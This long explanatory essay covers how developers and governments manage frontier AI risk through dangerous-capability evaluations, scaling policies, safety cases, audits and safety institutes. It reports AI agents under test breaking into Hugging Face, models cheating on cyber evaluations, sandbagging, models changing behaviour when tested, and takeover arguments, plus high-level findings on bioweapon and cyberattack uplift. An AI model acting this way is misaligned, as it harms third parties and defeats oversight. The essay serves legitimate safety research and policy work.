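# Managing advanced AI risk through evaluations, scaling policies, safety cases, audits and safety institutes

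## What evaluation-based risk management is

Evaluation-based risk management is an approach to the dangers of advanced AI in which developers and governments test what a system can do and use the results to decide which precautions it needs and whether to release it. AI companies, a few nonprofit testing groups and several governments have developed it since 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the safety assessments that new drugs, cars and airliners go through. The comparison holds only in part, because an aircraft maker knows what the aircraft is for, whereas AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it.

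The approach concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a marketing campaign. It gains these abilities through training, which adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so a developer whose weights are stolen permanently loses control of that model.

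Discussion of advanced AI risk centers on two kinds of harm, which the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, for example to make a weapon or attack a power grid. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems acting against the intentions of those responsible for them, for example by copying themselves onto outside computers and resisting removal. Catastrophic risk is the chance of either kind of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Shevlane and colleagues set a lower threshold for "extreme" risk, at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They excluded harm from models that perform their tasks poorly, which ordinary accuracy tests can detect. Laws set other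 thresholds.

### From a feared harm to a decision

Evaluation-based risk management follows a rough order. Someone describes how a harm could happen, tests whether the model has the ability the harm requires, and compares the result with a limit chosen beforehand. If the model is past the limit, the developer adds safeguards, argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, lets outsiders check, and leaves the decision to someone who can stop a release.

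In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and was then called ARC Evals, considered the case of a biological weapon. It reasoned that a person with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already, and worried that a model would supply that expertise to people who lack it. An account like this of who does the harm and what the AI system changes for them is called a threat model, and it shapes the tests that follow. If the concern is novices, testers need to know what novices can do with the model, whereas a model that only knows the textbook would add very little for a trained virologist.

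A dangerous-capability evaluation then tests whether the model could give that help. The quickest version is an exam. An uplift study is slower but more informative. One group attempts a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model, another attempts it without, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. In both kinds of test, the testers have to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools and sometimes further training. Skipping this step, called elicitation, can make a model look safer than it is. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason in steps. They also warned against testing only the finished product, because late safety training can hide what the underlying model can do.

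A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. Setting one requires a judgement about how much help from a model is too much. For help with building a weapon, the threshold might be the point at which a person with basic scientific training gets substantially further with the model than with a search engine. A company makes an if-then commitment when it promises a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated ability. It helps to write the promise before the model exists, because a company with a finished product and a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that its threshold was too cautious.

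A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. METR named two that a developer would need once a model could give serious help with biological weapons. The first is to prevent any user, inside or outside the company, from getting that help, whether through model refusals, monitoring or restricted access. The second is security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the weights and bypassing those restrictions. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it should not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. Theft is a risk as soon as the model exists, even if it is never released, so METR's answer for a developer that could not prevent it was to secure the weights as far as possible and build no more such models until its security was good enough. With both safeguards in place, the company could keep offering the model, whose abilities would probably also be useful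 in medical research.

No safeguard is perfect, so the developer still has to argue that the remaining risk is small enough. That argument draws on the test results, how often attackers got past the filters in trials, who can access the weights, and how quickly the company would notice abuse. The evidence is often inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse for its newest model. It had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it had concluded that it could no longer make a good enough case that the model was safe without these protections. A company in more of a hurry could have chosen to wait for proof of danger before adding them.

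So far, the developer has been evaluating its own models. Shevlane and colleagues considered internal testing essential because a company's researchers know the model's design and have the deepest access to it, but they also wanted independent researchers and auditors involved. In the weapon example, an outsider might repeat the uplift study, try to break the filters, or ask why the company dropped a test that had produced an awkward result. The last of these is hard to do without seeing unpublished material. METR (2026) did a version of this outside review when it examined the section on models that automate research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a published assessment of the catastrophic risk from the company's models. It then issued an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

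Evaluations protect people only if someone can act on a bad result. Possible responses range from delaying a model, to releasing a smaller one or limiting which customers can use it, to halting a training run. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that in a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. They also advised developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about when a model will be released. A company that makes such a promise has partly committed to releasing the model before testing begins.

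The same steps apply to loss of control. In the biology case the danger comes from the user, but here it comes from the model, so testers also need to know what the model is inclined to do. Shevlane and colleagues therefore paired capability tests with alignment evaluations, which look for a propensity to cause harm. They expected these to be the hardest tests to build. A model may say it has no objection to being shut down, but testers learn little from that about how it would behave with a real opportunity to prevent it. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb was to set inclination aside at first and treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or bad intent, until there is very strong assurance otherwise.

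### Evaluation, safety case, scaling policy, audit

People often use these four terms for one another. They name a measurement, an argument, a promise and a check.

Suppose an evaluation finds that novices get twice as far with the model as without it. That result alone doesn't settle whether anyone should release the model. A safety case addresses this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The evaluation would be one piece of evidence among many. The same model could have a sound safety case for use by vetted hospital researchers but none for release to the public.

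A responsible scaling policy ought to exist before either of them. It is a company's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic calls its policy the RSP, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR thought a good policy should state the limits beyond which further development would be unsafe, the protections in force, how models will be tested, and what the company will do if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, including a pause if needed. It should also give outsiders a way to check whether the company has kept its word.

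The term "audit" causes the most confusion. Shevlane and colleagues used it for an outside body's evaluation of a model, done to inform a judgement about the model's safety. In a stricter sense, closer to financial auditing, a third-party audit is one in which an outside body checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Under that definition, a research group that tests a model through the public interface has done an evaluation, not an audit. A developer can also pass an audit while its model poses a large danger. If a company sets its threshold for help with weapons far too high but follows its policy exactly, an auditor who checks only for compliance will find nothing wrong.

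### How the approach developed

AI risk evaluations began slightly before the theory behind them was set out. ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread and sustain themselves before their wider release, and OpenAI says it has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since the GPT-4 launch. Shevlane and colleagues set out the general scheme in May 2023. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and nonprofits.

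Scaling policies followed that September. Anthropic published its RSP on the 19th and, according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever their abilities outpaced its safety procedures. METR published its general proposal a week later. Some readers worried that METR was offering company promises as a substitute for regulation, and in October it reworded the passage, which now includes its expectation that voluntary commitments will be insufficient.

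Governments joined the effort in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to a separate UK government statement (2023), nine leading companies and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, backed collaboration on testing the next generation of models. Britain and the United States set up safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. By the UK AI Security Institute's own account, the two agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and late that year they published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

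At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each promised to publish a framework stating when a risk would be "deemed intolerable", and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies would set the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The frameworks were due before a summit in France in early 2025. Four more companies signed later, and by March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy.

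Binding laws followed. The European Union's AI Act began imposing duties on makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

During 2026, attention shifted from the finished model to the company developing it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR used models and information shared by AI companies to assess whether AI agents inside those companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that tests on the final version of a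 model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research sells evaluation services and so had an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

As a remedy, it proposed the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with working access inside an AI company. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described evaluators who could observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. A team from METR began to receive this access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its own embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

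How much access these assessors will have is already in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Anthropic conceded in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report what they find. For now, evaluators can hold a company to its own promises but have no common standard to audit it against.

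## Are the risks of advanced AI manageable engineering problems?

People who write evaluations and scaling policies are betting that they can treat advanced AI like other hazardous technologies, by identifying what could go wrong, adding safeguards, and continuing to build. This bet depends on four premises.

1. Testers can measure a dangerous ability before it does harm.
2. Developers can build safeguards that work, and can check that they work.
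3. There is enough time between the warning and the harm to respond.
4. Someone has both a reason to act on the warning and the power to do so.

How many of these premises must be true depends on the conclusion. Testing makes the world somewhat safer if some tests catch some dangers and some developers respond. The claim that one careful company can keep catastrophic misuse of its own models very unlikely requires all four premises, but only for that company. For the whole industry's risk to be low, careless developers must also act, or someone must make them. For loss of control, the tests and safeguards must work even if the model is working against them. An early halt to AI development would not require good tests or working safeguards, but it would require someone able to stop everyone.

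Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop scaling policies and now works at Anthropic, argued in detail that the risks are tractable in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He imagined a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model's coaching could give that person a substantial chance (he suggested more than 10%) of releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, the model would have crossed a "tripwire". Its developer would then need the two safeguards METR had named, against misuse and against theft of the weights. Without both, he argued, the developer should not deploy the model or even store it.

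Nobody can run the ideal test, which would involve novices making real weapons. Besides uplift studies that use a harmless substitute task, Karnofsky suggested having a human expert play a future AI over Slack to learn where novices most need help. The usual test in 2024 was much easier than the real task. Failing it suggests that a model is probably a poor weapons adviser, but passing doesn't show whether it is a good one, so easy tests stop being useful as models improve. Karnofsky proposed leaving a buffer by applying safeguards when a model seems close to the tripwire, the capability level that would require them. He conceded that testers will probably never be able to rule out that a given model has crossed it.

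Safety cases draw on the same premises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists three arguments that developers typically use: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The first argument depends on measurement, and developers can no longer use it once tests show that the model has the ability. They then have to argue that the safeguards work or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm, both of which are harder to show.

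The evidence on safeguards has improved since 2024, when Karnofsky wrote that users could talk models into helping with nearly any task. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. He was defending the company's record, in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), and a company can count only the attempts it notices. Still, blocked attempts are the kind of result to expect if the tractability argument is right.

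The timing looks less favorable. Karnofsky expected one to two years of voluntary experiments, then formal standards and outside audits, with regulation possible from about 2026. He warned against assuming that if-then commitments would be ready if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years. Regulation came roughly on his schedule, but the auditing standards did not.

On the will to act, Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard expected of its rivals. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and thought the scheme would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests how people respond to warnings by imagining conditions for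 a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that seems deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since met or nearly met all of the post's conditions, and development has continued. The test is easy to fail because the conditions were chosen in hindsight, but it does show how readily people come to treat a warning sign as an ordinary research finding.

### What other industries had

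The usual argument for optimism is that societies have made other dangerous technologies safe, and the favorite example is aviation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failures of less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No manufacturer tests an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts and the known behavior of materials. They learned much of this from crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, investigators repeatedly pressurized a fuselage in a water tank until it cracked, and traced the disasters to metal fatigue.

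The regulator can also refuse to approve an airplane. According to a Lawfare article on AI regulation, a new airplane needs approval before anyone flies it commercially, and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and landing. The system is weaker when the regulator relies on the manufacturer for safety assessments. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, after the regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing.

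AI does have small failures to learn from. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Hugging Face reported the July attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it. OpenAI later published two technical reports, which *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) treated as post-mortems with lessons for other companies. Aviation also learns from published accident reports, but OpenAI wrote its reports about itself, whereas a public body with a legal right to the wreckage investigates a plane crash. Engineers can also calculate roughly when metal fatigue will crack a part, but no theory predicts which abilities a training run will produce.

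Nuclear engineers worked out how to estimate the risk of accidents that had hardly ever happened. In their method, probabilistic risk assessment, they start with an event such as a burst pipe and diagram what could happen next: whether the pumps start, whether the backup works, whether the containment building holds. They assign each branch a probability and multiply the probabilities along each path. A second diagram traces each failure back to its possible causes. The calculation requires knowing how often parts such as pumps fail and which failures share a cause. Equivalent information isn't available for AI misuse. Unlike a pump failure, misuse is deliberate, and an attacker who gets past one filter will look for a weakness in the next.

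Nuclear regulators can refuse a license, and governments had their own reasons to be strict. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, because people living near a power plant bear the consequences of an accident. They add that public backlash in many countries badly damaged the nuclear power industry. A government has less reason to be strict about a model whose misuse would mostly hurt people abroad.

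Medicines are a better match because drug regulators also deal with products that nobody fully understands. Chemists often cannot predict what a new molecule will do in the body, so companies test it on a few people, then on more, with a comparison group. Regulation can work without knowledge of the mechanism because the maker has to show that the drug is safe and effective, and an official can refuse to approve it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide because the safety data were inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

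AI companies can copy the staged trials used for drugs, and some do. But a drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, while a model may recognize a test and change its behavior. Copied model weights also can't be recalled the way a drug can. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model, though governments can intervene in other ways.

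Financial auditors have a narrower job. They check a company's account of its own past against agreed rules, and they have access to the books and can be sued for carelessness. Even so, Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company. Andersen collapsed in 2002, and Congress created a board to inspect auditors. An AI auditor could check a claim such as "we ran these tests and acted on the results" in a similar way. But a claim that the model is safe is a prediction, which a financial auditor would not certify either. Liability is also weaker so far. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

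A legislature could establish real liability for AI harms, independent accident investigators and a regulator with the power to refuse approval, but it could not provide an equivalent of the physics that other engineering fields rely on, or ensure that the first serious accident is small.

### One chance to get it right

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, think the comparison fails when it comes to the accident record. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training rewards good behavior, but it leaves the system with drives that happened to produce that behavior during training and may produce very different behavior when circumstances change. A system much more capable than humans could satisfy almost any set of drives better if it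 had more resources and no one could switch it off. They expect that such a system would take control if it could, and that humanity would not survive.

For evaluations, the most important part of the argument concerns the moment when a system that wants control becomes able to take it. Until then, developers can watch the system misbehave, correct it and try again, but afterwards they cannot recover from a failure. Every test so far comes from the earlier period, when such a system had good reason to behave, and the methods refined on those tests will first be used under real conditions when nobody can fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers cannot reach after launch. Engineers still lose some probes despite understanding them very well, and nobody understands a large AI model nearly as well.

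On this view, today's tests could be accurate for every model so far and still give little information about a model that differs in the one respect that matters. Warning shots like the July break-in wouldn't help much either, because developers would be fixing what went wrong with agents too weak to get away with it. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* applies the point to company policies. It argues that if companies believe the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low, they should give a numerical estimate and let others criticize it.

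In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky rejects the idea that humanity fails by default unless several unlikely things go right. He sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with very little additional effort. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem". They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and that better AI also helps to detect deceptive AI.

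A stronger reply is that there may be no single first try. If abilities rise in small steps across many systems, some system will probably attempt something serious while it can still lose, and people will learn from the attempt. This requires the steps to stay small, and at least one badly motivated system has to act before it can win. Either condition could fail, and AI that speeds up AI research makes large steps more likely.

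Yudkowsky and Soares are right that success with weaker systems cannot show that a far stronger one is safe, and this seems enough to defeat any claim that present methods could keep the risk from superhuman AI low. Their much stronger conclusion, that disaster is nearly certain, also assumes that the AI's drives would almost always turn out badly and that the decisive step would come without useful warning. The evidence for both assumptions is thin. A person could reject their confidence and still think building such a system soon would be reckless.

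### Defenses outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also object to managing AI's risks by testing and restricting models, but they think the risks can be managed in other ways. Their main reason is that whether an ability is harmful depends on information the model doesn't have. A criminal planning a phishing attack may ask a model to summarize public profiles and then to write a persuasive email. Marketing staff make the same requests every day. The plan that turns these requests into fraud exists only in the attacker's software, so a model restricted enough to stop the attacker would be useless to the marketers.

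One proposal is to put the main defenses at the points an attack must pass through. Email filters and browser protections stop phishing no matter who wrote the message, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders no matter where the customer learned biology. Restricting models, by contrast, relies on a single barrier, which fails when someone steals the weights or trains a similar model more cheaply. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, adds that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. It also cites the precedent of automated tools that have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders benefited from them because they had better access to their own systems.

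Their position has moved somewhat closer to that of the evaluators. In the 2026 essay, they admit that governments have done little to build resilience and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also accept that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe alignment as one of many defenses and resilience as the neglected one that "must become central".

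The phishing example is a good argument against relying on model restrictions to prevent ordinary crime, but it applies less well to weapons. Coaching a novice through the whole production of a pathogen has few innocent uses, so blocking it deprives the public of little. Building resilience also takes time, and there may not be enough of it, so a few months of restricted access would most help a country that has not yet secured its hospitals. Defenders also need to know which threats to prepare for, and testing new models is one of the few ways to find out.

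On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system that pursued its instructions recklessly would fail in minor roles long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But the July agents were still being tested when they broke into another company, so the harm came from the screening stage itself. *AI is not normal technology*, another LessWrong post, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It nonetheless suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

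Narayanan has also set a limit on the theory. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July conference talk, he said it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves in a repeating cycle. In September he wrote that human control could break down if that cycle became fully closed, and that a closed cycle would be a better target for regulation than thresholds based on harm. To enforce such a rule, regulators would need to know how much of a company's research its AI does, and they would have to look inside the company to find out.

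### The missing number

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, accepts that the risks call for engineering discipline but complains that AI companies have not applied it. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* made this criticism early on and proposed building on established risk management instead. Campos and colleagues at SaferAI later set out what that would involve. A developer should first set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Their example is "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer should then build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen, with an estimate for each step. It should choose its ability thresholds, and decide how good the safeguards must be at each one, only after completing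 both steps.

Any two of these quantities determine the third. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a certain attack, and estimates that a model with no safeguards would raise the chance to 1 in 50. The safeguards then have to stop 95% of such attacks. If they stop only 80%, the chance is 1 in 250, four times the limit, and the developer must improve them or hold back the model.

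Scaling policies generally start with a capability threshold and a list of safeguards, without first stating how much risk is acceptable. Every such pair implies some level of accepted risk, but outsiders cannot see it, and the company may not know it either. If the company later loosens a safeguard, nobody can say how much more risk it has taken on. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, and that until then companies should at least publish their own.

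Stelling and colleagues, also at SaferAI, scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria based on this framework. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The scores compare written policies, which can differ from what companies do, with SaferAI's own ideal. They also date from December 2025, before the policy changes of 2026. Readers can still check the finding about risk tolerance by looking for a number in each policy.

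One reply is that the standard risk management steps don't yet fit frontier AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) found existing risk standards often abstract, not designed with frontier AI in mind and slow to update, though it recommended combining them with the companies' policies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists unsolved problems at each stage of the standard process. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, favored releasing risk management practices early and iterating on them, because he thought waiting for a mature method would be too slow.

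Narayanan and Kapoor object to the risk estimates themselves. An insurer can price car insurance using records of millions of past accidents, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates of its probability often differ by orders of magnitude. A company free to choose its own estimates could probably make any model appear to meet any risk tolerance.

That last problem is serious, but a company doesn't avoid it by leaving the number out, because saying that a threshold is cautious enough involves the same guess, unstated. If published estimates differed a hundredfold, a regulator would at least see how little anyone knows, which is a reason for wider safety margins. SaferAI and MIRI disagree about whether the risk can be managed, but both ask companies to put figures on it.

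Stelling and colleagues' scores also suggest which parts of risk management companies could adopt now. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 75% on governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them. It would score 28% on analyzing and evaluating risk, because none of the twelve has strong practices in that area.

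## How dangerous capabilities are tested

Testers can't let anyone carry out the real harm, so they test a model on a harmless substitute task and infer from the results what it could do. The hard part is choosing a task for which that inference holds.

### Making a test

Testers begin with a threat model, such as criminals with little technical skill breaking into a company's network and stealing its data. The criminals have to pick a target, get into one machine, work their way to the machines that hold something valuable, and copy the data out. Picking a target takes no special skill, and they can buy stolen passwords to get into the first machine. Finding a way through an unfamiliar network usually takes an experienced attacker, so amateurs tend to get stuck there. A model that helps only with the easy steps hardly changes the danger, however well it does them, so the test should cover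 the step where lack of skill now stops people.

The testers then build the substitute, called a proxy task. Here they could connect a few computers of their own, leave weaknesses in them, and hide a short piece of text, called a flag, on each machine the model has to reach. The proxy can be easier than a real attack, because it always has a solution and usually nobody is watching the network for intruders. It can also be harder, if the testers withhold tools that any criminal could download.

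Testers then try to elicit the model's capabilities. A model on its own only produces text, so they connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold for cyber tasks and raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an unoptimized one to reach a 25% success rate. In 2026 AISI found that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be moving, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the cap.

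A refusal shouldn't count as a lack of ability, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. When two Anthropic models declined one of the eight tasks in a test of research skill, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) treated the result as missing data, not as a failure. All this work also assumes that the model is trying, so deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, would invalidate the results.

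A model's score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how people score on the same test. AISI had specialists, mostly with PhDs, answer its science questions, and they averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The right comparison group depends on the threat model. It should be experts if the concern is that a model could replace them, and amateurs if the concern is that it could help amateurs.

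Scoring is simplest when a computer can check the answer, as with a hidden flag. Written plans need a marking scheme and a judge, which is now often another AI model. AISI's scheme for laboratory instructions runs from 1 to 10, and any score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. Without such a cutoff, partial credit can mislead, because a plan with nine correct steps and one fatal error might earn 90% and still fail every time. Testers also have to read what the model did, because it may have found the answer in a way the task forbids. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

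Finally, the testers compare the score with a capability threshold. Company policies usually describe thresholds in words, so the testers must decide which score on the proxy corresponds to those words. Suppose they choose 50% and the model scores 42%, with a margin of error of 12 points either way. The model's true score may be above the threshold. Whether the developer then treats the model as dangerous or safe depends on who has the burden of proof, which more statistics can't settle.

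### Biology and chemistry

AISI's knowledge tests are two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on designing experiments, laboratory technique and the output of scientific software. Models did worse than the human experts in 2022. They overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61%, about 60% higher than the biologists' baseline of 38%. Models' performance in chemistry lagged but was catching up quickly.

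Troubleshooting questions are more worrying than textbook ones because they test knowledge that a beginner would normally have to learn from someone more experienced. Each question describes a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions. Every frontier model that AISI was testing by late 2025 could beat the experts at troubleshooting, and the best model beat them by almost 90%. In mid-2025, models first outperformed experts on questions that included photographs from the laboratory. Models still did poorly on some longer tasks. In one computer-based design task, they could find the necessary pieces in online databases but struggled to put them together in the right order.

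These exams have reached the limit that Karnofsky described for easy tests. Once every leading model beats the experts, a high score no longer distinguishes a good tutor from a dangerous one. To learn more, developers have to run studies with human participants.

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't, ideally with people assigned at random. The uplift ratio is the first group's average score divided by the second's. Anthropic ran an uplift trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without its safeguards. According to the system card Anthropic published with the model, the internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, a ratio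 of about 2.5. That was high enough to contribute to Anthropic's decision to turn on stronger protections.

The ratio needs careful interpretation because it depends heavily on how well people do without the model. If the internet group had averaged 50%, even a model that produced perfect plans could not have raised the ratio above 2. Anthropic's groups were also small, and they produced documents rather than organisms.

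AISI reported the result of a similar trial as an odds ratio. Non-experts who used frontier models to write instructions for a virology experiment had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this is a smaller effect than being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have, an uplift ratio of 2.7. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, about 82% of the model group would have, a ratio of only 1.6.

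Even with a good plan, an experiment can fail if the person running it lacks practical skill or doesn't notice when something looks wrong. AISI has said that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that the model helped, because the most motivated participants may have both used it more and worked harder at the tasks.

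*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), the largest published test of AI assistance in the laboratory, found no clear benefit. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work through a set of laboratory tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. Pooling the tasks, the study estimated that using a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

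That interval covers both a slight hindrance and a more than twofold improvement, so the trial can't show that the models were harmless. But it makes it hard to believe that mid-2025 models could turn an ordinary novice into a competent virologist, whatever their exam scores suggested. Unfortunately, the result was already becoming outdated when it was published, because a laboratory trial takes months to organize, run and analyze, and companies replace their models faster than that. By December 2026 the participants would have had far better help from newer models, and a null result from 2025 provides little reassurance about those.

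### Cyberattacks

Cyber tests are quicker to run because the whole task is done on a computer. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a human would need, from novice to expert. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. By late 2025, they completed 50%. That year, AISI also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience.

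Most of these tasks are isolated puzzles, but in a real attack each step depends on the last. To approximate a real attack, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through unaided. Its trends report covered the first three of nine flags in one range. Models increasingly found the easiest of the three but rarely found the other two, even though AISI tested each flag separately, so a model didn't have to work its way to a flag before attempting it. A reader in December 2025 could reasonably have concluded from the report that models were still poor at carrying out attacks, despite being good at isolated puzzles.

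That conclusion was out of date within months. In 2026 AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had improved significantly on multi-step simulations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of them end to end. The trends report had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long they take a human, was doubling about every eight months. AISI now says that the doubling has sped up and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends.

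AISI also compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart found that another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading US closed models. If these gaps hold, an evaluation that finds a new attack ability in a closed model gives defenders some warning before the ability is freely available, though less than it did for most of 2025.

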